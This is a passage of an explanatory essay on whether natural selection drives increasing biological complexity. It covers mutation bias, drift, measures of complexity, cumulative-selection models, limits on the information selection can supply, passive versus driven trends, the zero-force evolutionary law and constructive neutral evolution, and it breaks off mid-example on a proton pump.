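# Does Selection Produce Increasing Complexity Over Time?

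## What random variation, selection and complexity mean

In evolution by natural selection, mutation produces new variants whether or not they are useful, and the variants that survive and reproduce better become more common. Biologists have argued since before Darwin about whether evolution tends to make living things more complex, and both answers look reasonable. The first organisms were single cells with little internal structure, and their descendants include oak trees, honeybee colonies and human brains. But after billions of years, most organisms are still microbes, and many lineages have become simpler. Many parasites have lost parts that their ancestors had, and the vertebrate skull has fewer bones than it once did.

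Some of the disagreement about whether complexity has risen is about facts, but a good deal of it is about what the words mean. Two people who agree on every fossil can still disagree if one considers the most complex animal alive and the other the typical lineage, or if one counts cell types and the other counts genes.

### In what sense mutation is random

Mutations are caused by things such as copying errors and chemical damage to DNA. Biologists call them random because their usefulness does not cause them to occur. In *Mutation*, the philosopher Sober (2024) traces this view to Darwin and analyses the experiment that most biologists think settled the matter. In the early 1950s, Joshua and Esther Lederberg grew bacteria on a plate, pressed velvet against it, and used the velvet to print the same pattern of cells onto several plates containing a virus or a drug. Resistant colonies grew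 in the same positions across these plates, so resistant cells must already have been in those positions on the original plate, before any exposure to the virus or drug.

Mutations can be random in this sense and still differ in how likely they are. A single DNA letter can change into any of the other three, and one of those changes (a "transition") swaps it for a chemically similar letter. With no bias, transitions would make up a third of single-letter mutations. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) reports that they make up about 54 per cent in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The researchers deleted DNA-repair genes to make strains with very different biases, from 97 per cent transitions to 2 per cent, and measured the effects of about 100 single mutations in each. Strains that reversed the ancestral bias had the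 largest share of beneficial mutations, and strains that exaggerated it had up to ten times fewer. This is probably because the species had already acquired many of the helpful transitions but had undergone few of the other mutations. The bias therefore affects which beneficial mutations are available to selection. A review, *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, similarly concludes from studies of adaptation in many settings that the variant that wins most often is frequently one that mutation produces at an extreme rate, rather than the fittest one available.

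A more serious challenge to the idea of random mutation is the claim that important genes mutate less, as if they had evolved protection. Monroe and colleagues reported this for the plant *Arabidopsis*, where essential genes seemed to have a mutation rate as low as half that of others. Critics attributed the result to errors in identifying mutations. In the newest test, *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, Radrizzani and Hurst (2026) pooled over 3,500 spontaneous mutations in *E. coli* and ran a parallel analysis in yeast. Genes for essential or abundant proteins did not mutate less in either species. Mutation rate did depend on the local DNA sequence, with the most mutable three-letter stretches mutating about ten times as often as the least mutable. Even if Monroe's group had been right, the result would have shown only that some regions are better protected on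 average, not that a particular mutation arises because an organism needs it.

Mutation could add parts more often than it removes them, or the reverse, and still be random in the sense that evolutionary theory requires.

### Selection, fitness and drift

Selection is the non-random half of the process. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) listed three conditions for it, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers probably the most cited summary of what selection needs. First, individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour. Second, those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction. Third, parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations, or as Lewontin put it, "fitness is heritable." While all three conditions hold, the population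 will evolve.

The list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would qualify as well as genetic. It also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The list does not require organisms either, and Lewontin's own examples include bare RNA molecules that an enzyme copies in a test tube. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the original would multiply about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant more than a millionfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

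Complexity is also missing from the list. If the simpler of two variants leaves more descendants, the three conditions lead to simplicity.

Populations also change by luck, which biologists call drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* opens with a land snail whose shell may be yellow, pink or brown. The proportions vary from place to place, and biologists have disputed why since the 1950s. Suppose a wood has equal numbers of yellow and pink snails, and birds that cannot tell the colours apart eat most of them before the breeding season. Colour then has no effect on which snails survive. If four survive, all four will be the same colour one time in eight, and the other colour will be gone from the wood. If 400 survive, the yellow share will be between 45 and 55 per cent about nineteen times in twenty. Drift is therefore strongest in small populations.

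Now suppose the birds find pink snails easier to see, so that each survivor has a 60 per cent chance of being yellow. Yellow snails now have higher fitness, which is a variant's expected success at surviving and reproducing in a given environment. Fitness is only an expectation, so with four survivors, pink snails will still be in the majority about 18 per cent of the time, though with 400 they practically never will. Philosophers have argued over whether to call this outcome drift or selection. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Roberta Millstein, is to judge by the process and ignore the result. On this view, it was selection with an unlikely outcome, because colour made a causal difference to survival. Under either name, a trait such as an additional body part can spread in a small population even if it is useless or somewhat harmful.

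### What counts as complexity

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea has helped make complexity measurable. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, McShea (1996) proposed that a system is more complex the more types of parts or interactions it has, regardless of their function. On this definition, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one, and a dead animal as complex as a live one.

Many readers will feel that measuring structure alone misses the point of complexity, and McShea conceded that the complaint was serious. He defended the approach partly on practical grounds, because biologists often do not know what a feature is for, or whether it is for anything. It is unclear, for example, whether it matters that humans have five fingers. He also wanted to avoid circularity. If researchers choose their criteria with highly capable organisms such as humans in mind, they are almost guaranteed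 to find a trend with humans near the top, which makes the test worthless. Measuring only structure at least leaves open the possibility that humans are not unusually complex.

This kind of complexity, called structural complexity here, comes in several varieties. McShea distinguished parts from the interactions among them, and for each he distinguished the number of kinds from the number of levels. Levels of parts are nested: a eukaryotic cell contains the descendants of simpler cells, an animal contains many such cells, and a colony may contain many animals. Levels of interactions resemble a chain of command, with early steps in an embryo's development setting off later, more specific ones. Most recent work uses two measures, the number of part types at one level and the number of levels, which McShea (2021), in *Evolution of Complexity*, calls horizontal and vertical. The two need not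 rise together. One animal can also have fewer parts than another but more interactions among them, so McShea doubted that anyone could give a useful meaning to "overall" complexity.

Genome size turned out to be a poor guide to how "advanced" an organism is. It had once looked like a way around the difficulty, because biologists expected more advanced organisms to need more DNA to build them. McShea thought there was little reason to expect this. A uniform substance such as mayonnaise can have a complicated recipe, and a complicated structure can come from a simple one.

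Other researchers want a measure tied to what organisms do. Butterworth, Rogers and Wills (2026), in *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity*, distinguish total structural complexity from functional complexity, the part whose variation measurably affects fitness. Unlike a count of parts, functional complexity depends on the environment. A limb specialised for seizing prey adds to it only where there is prey to seize. Past a certain point, further differentiation may bring no advantage and some disadvantage, so structural complexity can grow while functional complexity stays the same. Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025), in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, propose measuring the complexity of the strategies by which organisms survive and reproduce. By this measure, a jellyfish that can reproduce with or without sex, and can return from maturity to an immature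 stage, is more complex than a salmon that breeds once and dies. Another measure, functional information, is central to a recently proposed general law. It measures how rare the configurations are that perform a chosen function well enough.

The South American lungfish, an air-breathing fish, shows how widely the results of these measures can differ. In *The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution*, Schartl, Woltering and colleagues (2024) put its genome at about 91 billion DNA letters, roughly 30 times the human figure and the largest that anyone had then sequenced in an animal. But its body has become simpler in at least one respect. The ancestor it shares with the African lungfishes lost its limb-like fins, probably because it lost the stretches of DNA that switch on a limb-building gene. The lungfish has the same number of levels of nesting as a human,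 since both are single bodies made of many cells.

The extra DNA probably adds little functional complexity. Most of the growth is in regions between and within genes, and about 90 per cent of it consists of repeats, which are further copies of existing parts and hardly new kinds of part. *Relaxation of Natural Selection in the Evolution of the Giant Lungfish Genomes* offers an explanation. Lungfish genes show signs of weaker selection than those of other vertebrates, so the genome may have grown because selection did little to limit it. Other organisms also have huge genomes. The largest known belongs to a small fern and is over 50 times the size of the human genome, as Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024) report in *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*.

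### Four different claims about a rise

Even with a single measure of complexity, such as the number of kinds of part, "complexity increases" can mean at least four things. It can refer to the maximum, the average, the minimum or the share of lineages that become more complex. Suppose five species each have three kinds of part, and each leaves one descendant species. If the descendants have two, two, three, three and ten kinds, the maximum has risen from three to ten and the average from three to four, but the minimum has fallen from three to two. Only one lineage has become more complex, while two have become simpler. Whether complexity has increased in this example depends on which meaning is used.

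A rise in maximum complexity is the easiest kind of increase to produce, because it takes only one lineage. Hardly anyone disputes that it has happened for life as a whole. The first organism was almost certainly about as simple as an organism can be, and McShea said in Discover's *Onward and Upward?* that anyone can see it was simpler than a modern beetle or reptile. If life starts near a lower limit, its maximum complexity can rise just because lineages spread out from there, without any bias towards complexity. This is called a passive trend.

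Average complexity is harder to measure because it can be taken over species or over individuals, and in a count of individuals microbes would far outnumber everything else. The sample also has to be unbiased. Evolutionists have often cited impressive increases, such as the folding of the vertebrate brain, but these examples cannot show that the average rose, since an equal number of decreases might cancel them out.

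The minimum complexity rises only if the simplest forms die out or become more complex. This has not happened in life as a whole. As *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2026) points out, animals joined single-celled life without replacing it. The minimum can rise within a smaller group, and McShea argued that if it does so while the group is gaining species, some bias towards increase is probably at work. A minimum that stays the same is compatible with either a bias or no bias.

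The claim that most lineages become more complex is closest to what people usually mean when they say that evolution pushes towards complexity. To test it, researchers must compare many ancestors with their own descendants and count the increases and decreases in complexity. The ancestors must not be too close to the minimum possible complexity, because a lineage at the minimum can only stay there or become more complex. Finding more increases than decreases would not establish the cause, which could be selection for complexity or a mutation process that adds parts more readily than it removes them.

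### How the belief in a general rise took hold

For most of the history of evolutionary thought, few people saw a need for such tests. In 1809, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck included a tendency towards greater complexity in his theory of how species change. Herbert Spencer later argued that everything in the universe, including societies, passes from uniform to differentiated. Darwin was more guarded, writing in a notebook of 1838–39 that there is "no necessary tendency in the simple animals to become complicated". He added that perhaps all of them will have done so anyway, because the growing complexity of others kept changing their circumstances. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* treats this as a claim about maximum complexity, but the words "all perhaps" suggest a broader claim, closer to one about most lineages. Well into the twentieth century, Edward Drinker Cope,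 Julian Huxley and many others shared the general impression that complexity increases, often ranking humans at the top. From the 1960s a few biologists, including George Williams and Lewontin, began to express doubts.

In *Complexity and evolution: What everybody knows* (1991), McShea found a consensus at least a century old that complexity increases as life evolves, and almost no evidence for it. Most of the literature gave theoretical reasons why complexity should increase, and few of the empirical studies were rigorous. People seemed to know that complexity rises, he wrote, "as surely as they know that evolution has occurred". He suggested that cultural or perceptual biases might be sustaining the belief, and he urged biologists to stop theorising and start measuring. More than thirty years later, Veit and colleagues judged that this shift had still not happened, apart from McShea's own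 work, and that most biologists continued to believe that complexity rises.

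## How cumulative selection builds adaptations, and how fast

An eye has many parts, and random variation would almost never produce all of them in one step. Cumulative selection does not need such luck because it keeps partial successes, and each round of variation builds on them. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference with a computer program that had to reach a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The program started from random letters, made copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and repeated the process with that copy.

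### The phrase-matching model

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) calculates how long such a search takes in a simpler version with no population and no copying. This version works like a combination lock with 23 wheels, one for each letter of the line without its spaces, and 26 letters on each wheel. On every try, the searcher spins each wrong wheel with probability μ and leaves the correct wheels alone. With an alphabet of b letters, a spun wheel stops on the right letter with probability 1/b, so each wrong wheel has probability p = μ/b of becoming correct on each try.

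The table compares three ways of searching for a line of L letters. The numbers are for L = 23, b = 26 and μ = 1 (every wrong wheel spins every time).

| Search | Expected number of tries | For the 23-letter line | At one try per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | b^L | about 3.5 × 10^32 | about 10^25 years |
| Cumulative, in a fixed order | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 | about 10 minutes |
| Cumulative, in any order | about (ln L + 0.577)/p | about 97 | under 2 minutes |

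Random guessing keeps no letters from one try to the next, so all 23 have to come right in the same try. In the fixed-order search, a letter counts only if all those before it are right. Each letter takes 1/p tries on average, but the total is slightly below L/p because one try sometimes gets several letters in a row. If letters can come right in any order, the first few come quickly because many letters are still wrong. With d letters wrong, the chance that one of them comes right is about d × p, so the wait is about 1/(dp) tries. Adding up the waits from d = L down to d = 1 gives the formula in the table.

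Doubling the length of the line squares the number of random guesses needed, but it only roughly doubles the fixed-order search and adds about 18 tries to the any-order search. Rare variation slows a cumulative search but leaves it practical. If each wrong wheel spins only once in a hundred tries, the fixed-order search takes about 60,000 tries, or 17 hours. Having many searchers helps random guessing little. Arthur calculates that a billion individuals making a billion guesses each could expect to find a line of only 12 letters.

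### The conditions for cumulative selection

Arthur uses the lock, which never reproduces, to argue that cumulative selection does not require reproduction. Arthur's three requirements are variation (the system's features vary randomly), differential persistence (some of its states last longer than others) and memory (each state lasts about as long as the states just before it). When these conditions hold, changes that make the system more durable tend to stay, and other changes soon replace those that make it less durable. The lock meets all three, since a lock with more correct letters has fewer wheels left to spin and each try starts from the letters already found.

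Adaptations build up only when all the conditions are met. Random guessing retains nothing from earlier guesses. Drift retains earlier changes, but neutral variants do not differ in how long they can be expected to last. Passing gravel through finer and finer meshes sorts it by size, but the meshes can only filter the sizes that were there at the start.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are Arthur's conditions applied to a population of reproducing organisms. The state is the mix of traits in the population, such as the share x of finches with long beaks. If long beaks give a small advantage s, that share grows by about s × x(1 − x) per generation, so differences in fitness determine how long each mix lasts. The resemblance between parents and offspring supplies the memory. However, how long a mix lasts does not determine the direction of change, because a population with hardly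 any long beaks changes as slowly as one with hardly any short beaks. Predicting the direction also requires knowing which beak is fitter.

Arthur's conditions also cover cases that Lewontin's exclude. Suppose animals with more gut microbes have more young, but the young pick up their own microbes at random from a shared pool. Offspring then do not resemble their parents in how many microbes they carry, which breaks Lewontin's third condition. The population's average still stays close to the previous generation's, which is enough to meet Arthur's conditions. Arthur also counts the training of neural networks, although its changes are not purely random.

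### What stops adaptations from accumulating

So far the lock has never lost a correct letter. If each correct wheel also spins, with probability ν per try, gains and losses eventually balance. The share of letters that are right at any moment settles at μ/(μ + (b − 1)ν). For the whole line to appear reasonably often, that share has to be at least 1 − 1/L, which requires

ν ≤ μ / [(b − 1)(L − 1)].

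This limit is the error threshold for a search in any order. For the 23-letter line with μ = 1, the threshold is a rate of one spin per correct wheel in 550 tries, and at that rate the complete line shows a little over a third of the time. If each correct wheel spins once in 20 tries, fewer than half the letters are right at any moment, and the complete line appears about once in 130 million tries. The threshold falls as the line gets longer, so longer adaptations need more accurate copying.

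Mutations in organisms occur at useful sites as well as others, so selection has to preserve the useful sites by removing damaged copies. If each of L sites mutates with probability u, the probability that a copy has no mutations is about e^(−Lu). When half of the copies die in each generation, selection can keep the population free of errors only if at least half are undamaged, so L must be below about 0.69/u. Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, credits this result to Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who were studying the origin of life. An early self-copying molecule with an error rate of 1 per cent per site could have reliably maintained only about 69 sites.

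The lock also lets each letter become correct regardless of the others. Arthur contrasts this with the puzzle of changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every stage. All four letters differ, but the route HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL takes five changes, because the third letter has to become an L before it can become an I. Some pairs of words have no route between them. The biological counterpart is a fitness valley, where a better form exists but every intermediate survives or reproduces less well than the present form. Selection removes the intermediates, so the population stays where it is unless drift carries it across.

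How soon a population gets stuck depends on how much its genes interact. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss two extremes of the NK model, a standard model that lets researchers set how many sites alter each other's effects on fitness. Suppose a bacterium starts with a random sequence of 5 million DNA letters. If no sites interact, mutation and selection always reach the best possible sequence, changing about three-quarters of the letters. If all sites interact, evolution stops after about 17 improvements, with roughly one letter in 300,000 changed. Any further single change would reduce fitness, even though better sequences exist. Real genomes fall between these extremes, and Peck and Waxman describe interactions as ubiquitous in living organisms.

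A population can also fail to reach a peak without being stuck. According to *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), even a local peak would take infeasibly long to find on some fitness landscapes, including fairly smooth ones that lack the kind of interaction that creates valleys.

### How fast selection can add information

The number of young that die in each generation limits how much selection can change. Several researchers have tried to express this limit in bits, where one bit decides between two equally likely options. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) defends a limit that dates from a 1995 paper. Worden counts a gain of one bit when a species starts with half its members blue-eyed and half brown-eyed, and selection makes them all blue-eyed. Under this limit, if each pair has n offspring on average, the species gains less than about log2(n/2)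 bits per generation over the long term. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen, and it covers all the species' traits combined.

Actual gains would usually be slower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. An individual has about a one in 10^12 chance of getting all 40 bits right by luck, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of 4 bits each. At the start of a stage, about one individual in 16 has the improvement by chance. With a 2 per cent advantage, the improvement takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The whole organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation, even if the necessary variants are always available.

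In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated a far higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if offspring are mutated copies of one parent, but on the order of √G bits if they combine the genes of two parents. With 100 million sites, the number of good sites typically varies by about 5,000 from one individual to another, and removing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000.

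Recombination, the combining of the parents' genes, renews variation without doing damage. Potter (2026), in *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition*, simulates 100 creatures with 200 genes each to show what happens without it. Once most of a creature's genes are good, a random mutation is more likely to spoil a good gene than to repair a bad one. Children are therefore less fit than their parents on average, and selection has to make up this loss before fitness can rise. Recombination gives some children more good genes than either parent and others fewer, but in a model like this it leaves the average unchanged.

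Worden calls MacKay's model irrelevant to any living species because it treats fitness as a sum of separate contributions. Many processes in a cell are chains of chemical reactions, each needing its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others cannot make up for it. Worden also objects that MacKay counts good sites in the genome, whereas the 1995 limit concerns observable features of the organism. The two limits therefore partly concern different quantities. Worden concedes that the 1995 derivation was not a rigorous proof.

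Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, did prove a general limit that is much looser than Worden's. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds of where a population ends up from what they would be under mutation and drift alone. They measure the cost of selection by how unequally individuals reproduce. The cost is one bit if half the population leaves no offspring and the other half reproduces equally. The early limits allowed a gain in information no larger than the cost. Hledík and colleagues show that the gain can be up to N times the cost in an asexual population of N individuals, and up to 2N times in a sexual population where selection acts on both parents.

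The early limits were stricter because they ignored chance. A new mutation carried by one of N individuals has a 1 in N chance of taking over the population by drift. Selection could make this certain in a single generation if only the mutant reproduced, but the cost of selection would be extremely high, and each bit of cost would yield only one bit of information. A slight advantage acting over many generations improves the odds at a much lower cost. Under favourable assumptions, 600 million bits could accumulate in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome could store. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changes in its direction could have undone earlier gains.

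One bit per generation is therefore not a general limit on evolution. Worden's objection still matters for how closely real species approach the higher limit, because weak selection works best when many sites have small, fairly independent effects. Organs whose parts have to fit together exactly may well evolve at closer to Worden's pace.

### How much information selection can maintain

Selection also has to preserve what it has already built, since mutation keeps damaging it. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much of a mammal's genome selection could protect from this damage. He started from the principle of "one mutation, one death", which says that a mild mutation causes as many deaths as a severe one. For example, a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers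 before it causes a death. Yudkowsky assumed about one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million DNA letters. Selection could then protect only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes, out of the 3 billion in the human genome.

Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it did not give the expected result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. A later summary on the discussion forum LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if each mutation leads to one death, each death can remove many mutations, because the individuals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If individuals carry M harmful mutations on average, the number typically varies by about √M between individuals,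 and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √M. Selection can therefore keep up with about √M new mutations per individual in each generation. For a genome of L sites with mutation rate u, u × L can be as large as about √L, so L can be as large as about 1/u². At Yudkowsky's mutation rate, that is far more than 3 billion sites.

The inverse-square result assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the least fit, so it does not establish that the whole human genome is useful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but kept the broader view that evolution is slow and limited, partly because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a genome can have more functional DNA letters than bits produced by selection. Yudkowsky agreed that this can happen when a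 gene is duplicated and the two copies take on different functions, because copying supplies most of the second gene and selection has to provide only the differences. Yudkowsky maintained that both copies would still need protection from mutation.

Watkins posed the problem more exactly with a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, wants to send a message to Bob. She can choose which fruit flies breed in her cell, but she cannot edit their genes. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send this way, called the channel capacity, measures how much selection can put into a single genome.

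In Watkins's model, each genome is a string of ones and zeros, and Alice breeds from the half of the flies that best match an ideal string. With a mutation rate u of 1 in 1,000, she can keep a genome free of errors only if it is no longer than about 690 bits. If the flies reproduce sexually and have very long genomes, the capacity rises to about 0.115/u², or 115,000 bits. A population of a few hundred is enough to approach this figure, which assumes that each fly draws its genes from the whole breeding population. With two parents per fly, the capacity is somewhat lower. Without recombination, it is only on the order of (log N)/u for a population of N, and matching the sexual figure would take an impossibly large population.

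The genome can hold this much information only by spreading it very thinly. With 10 million sites, each would match Alice's ideal string only about 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Hledík and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each. Selection shifted the odds at each gene so slightly that one gene held less than a tenth of a bit. Together the genes held about 88 bits, and this took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

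It is unknown whether organisms store much information this way. This method would suit traits such as height, which depend on a great many genes with small effects. But Watkins did not know whether such diffuse codes could evolve and remain stable under natural selection. Some parts of a genome also have to be exactly right for a cell to work at all, and the limit of roughly 1/u still applies to them.

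### What the model leaves out

Unlike evolution, Dawkins's program starts with a target. Arthur replies that the model addresses a question that works backward from something that already exists, such as an eye. Could random variation have led to it from a patch of light-sensitive cells in a reasonable time? The target then represents the only peak on a fitness landscape. This is a fair approximation for selective breeding or short periods of evolution, but over longer periods the environment and other species change which forms are fit.

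The number of tries depends on how many letters are wrong, not on what the line says, so a much simpler row of 23 As takes as long to find as the line from *Hamlet*. The model explains how selection can reach a form that random guessing would practically never find, whether or not that form has many different parts. Here, as under Lewontin's conditions, the simpler form can win, which happened when cave-dwelling fish lost their sight.

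Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them. The phrase-matching model has a limit of this kind. Its line has 23 letters, each chosen from 26, so a perfect match contains at most about 108 bits. Once the letters match, selection can only repair errors, because nothing in the model lengthens the line or replaces it with another.

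## How complexity can rise without being selected for

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the rise in life's complexity is a passive trend in which life spreads away from a lower limit. He compared this to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Because only the wall can stop the drunk, the drunk always ends up in the gutter without heading for it.

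### Spreading away from a lower limit

A random walk makes the argument quantitative. Suppose a lineage's complexity starts at zero, the lowest possible value, and goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability. If a step would take it below zero, it stays at zero. After n steps, the average complexity of many such lineages is about √(2n/π) − ½.

| | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
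|---|---|---|
| Average complexity | about 7.5 | about 79 |
| Typical maximum among 1,000 lineages | about 34 | about 340 |
| Commonest value | 0 | 0 |
| Share of lineages at zero | 8 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

The average and the maximum keep rising, but they grow only about tenfold when the number of steps grows a hundredfold. Zero remains the most common value, though one and two are nearly as common. Gould thought the history of life followed this pattern, with bacteria still the most common organisms and a long tail of rarer, more complex ones.

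A lineage at a complexity of 79 is as likely to lose complexity over its next 100 steps as to gain it. The average rises only because lineages cannot fall below zero, so the trend is passive. In a driven trend, increases are more frequent or larger than decreases across many lineages, including those far from zero. If each step went up 51 per cent of the time, the average after 10,000 steps would be about 225, and the most common value would be near 200.

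McShea introduced the terms "passive" and "driven" in 1994. Gregory (2008) explains in *Evolutionary Trends* that the difference matters for predicting what comes next. If intelligence has risen among primates and the trend is driven, further increases are likely. If the trend is passive, a species far from the lower limit, such as humans, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

Calling a trend passive or driven does not specify its cause. Selection can produce a passive trend by removing any organism that falls below a certain complexity, so that lineages can spread only towards greater complexity. The lower limit can also be physical, since no organism has fewer than one cell. Selection can also produce a driven trend, but Gregory notes that such a trend can also come from the way organisms develop, if some kinds of change arise more readily than others.

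Gould's argument assumes that increases and decreases are about equally likely away from the limit. Researchers can test this in several ways, and Gregory considers comparing ancestors with their descendants the most powerful. Two theories imply that increases should be more likely than decreases, even if selection never favours them.

### The zero-force evolutionary law

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue that complexity tends to rise in every evolving system unless something holds it back. *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, the first chapter of their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*, illustrates this with a new picket fence whose pickets are all identical. Pollen stains one picket, a passing animal chips the paint on another, and a third goes mouldy at the bottom. Because different accidents happen to different pickets, the pickets become less alike. An owner can keep them alike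 by regularly repairing and painting the fence, but the accidents continue.

McShea and Brandon call this principle the zero-force evolutionary law because they think complexity increases when no force acts on it. They use "complexity" to mean only structural complexity, and they apply the same reasoning to differences between species, which they call diversity.

In *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory* (2020), Brandon and McShea give the example of a reptile with ten teeth, each 20 millimetres long. At every step, each tooth becomes 1 millimetre longer or shorter with equal chance. The variance of their lengths, a measure based on squared differences from the average, is then expected to rise by one per step. After 30 steps it is about 30, which puts a typical tooth about 5.5 millimetres from the average.

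The difference in length between two teeth tends to grow because it cannot fall below zero. Teeth that already differ are as likely to become more alike at the next step as less alike, but teeth of equal length can only stay equal or separate. The difference therefore behaves much like complexity in Gould's argument. It averages about 6 millimetres after 30 steps and 12 millimetres after 120.

Now suppose that teeth shorter than 15 millimetres cannot pierce food, and that the jaw has no room for teeth longer than 25. The variance levels off at about 10, so after 30 steps it is about 20 below the zero-force expectation. This shortfall measures how strongly selection and the limited room in the jaw have held complexity down. *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* (McShea, Wang and Brandon, 2019) derives general equations for the probability that complexity will have increased after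 a given time and for the expected size of the increase. Any difference between the expected and the actual change is due to selection and constraint.

On this view, the puzzle is why organisms are not more complex. Brandon and McShea conclude that selection must have opposed complexity fairly consistently, though they call this an educated guess.

McShea and Leonore Fleming tested the law on fruit flies, as Quanta Magazine's *The Surprising Origins of Life's Complexity* recounts. Laboratory flies have steady warmth, plenty of food and no predators, so selection removes fewer of their mutations. The law implies that their parts should be more varied than those of wild flies, and Fleming and McShea found this pattern in published descriptions of 916 laboratory lines. Some flies had irregular legs, and others had antenna segments of different shapes. The palaeontologist Douglas Erwin objected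 that the study covered only adults. Mutations that disrupt development kill flies before they mature, even in a laboratory, so selection had not stopped. The result still fits the idea that weaker selection lets parts diverge, but many of the differences look more like defects than the beginnings of new organs.

### Whether "no force" is a matter of choice

Philosophers have also questioned whether the principle is a law at all. In *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012) consider a population split equally between two variants of a gene, with no selection and no new mutations. Drift will eventually eliminate one variant, so variation falls where the law seems to require a rise. The law applies only without forces or constraints, and McShea and Brandon reply that the absence of mutation is a constraint. But they also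 count mutation as a force, so no population could meet the law's conditions, with or without mutation.

Whether populations become more different also depends on where they start. McShea and Brandon allow for selection within each population, as long as it acts independently in each. Suppose one population has an average height of 3 feet 1 inch and another 6 feet 11 inches, and selection pushes each towards a height drawn at random from between 3 and 7 feet. Their average heights will almost certainly become closer. Barrett and colleagues accept that the law correctly predicts the result of pure drift on an open-ended scale, as with the teeth, but they deny that it holds for every starting point.

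They propose a different baseline, in which nothing changes without selection, drift, mutation or migration. Both sides would predict the same future for the ten teeth, but they disagree about whether random change is part of the background or one of the causes. Brandon and McShea concede that observation alone cannot settle this, and compare it to the choice between Aristotle's physics and Newton's. A pen lying on a desk fits both Aristotle's view that objects naturally rest and Newton's view that they naturally keep a constant velocity. Physicists adopted Newton's baseline because it made for better physics.

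The choice of baseline affects what biologists need to explain, although it does not affect how fast parts diverge. If divergence is the default, a row of teeth that stays uniform for millions of years is evidence of selection or constraint. A biologist who treats stasis as the default can reach the same conclusion, but only after estimating how much random change to expect.

### Constructive neutral evolution

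The zero-force law concerns how parts become different from each other. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’* points out that constructive neutral evolution increases the number of parts. In this process, a system comes to depend on a part that gave no advantage when it first appeared. The geneticist Hermann Muller described the core idea in 1918, and Michael Gray and other Canadian biologists developed it in the 1990s.

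Cells copy a gene into RNA before making a protein from it. In many species, enzymes then change some of the RNA's letters, a process called RNA editing. Without these corrections the protein does not work, so it seems odd that the gene does not have the right letters to begin with. Gray proposes that the enzyme gained its ability to change RNA by mutation, before any gene needed correcting. This surplus capacity did no harm, so it persisted. Later, a mutation damaged a gene, but the enzyme corrected the RNA, so the protein still worked and the mutation could spread by drift. Once it had spread, the cell could no longer do without the enzyme.

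At first, one reverse mutation in the gene would make the enzyme unnecessary again. But while the enzyme is present, other genes can also acquire mutations that it masks. If it corrects 50 sites, reverse mutations must repair all 50 before the cell can safely lose it, and the first 49 repairs bring no benefit.

The best experimental evidence comes from a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. The pump includes a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other eukaryotes, the ring has two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third, Vma11, and need all three. The ring has ten places, according to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, although earlier work assumed six. In fungi, Vma3 fills eight of them, and Vma11 and Vma16 fill one each.

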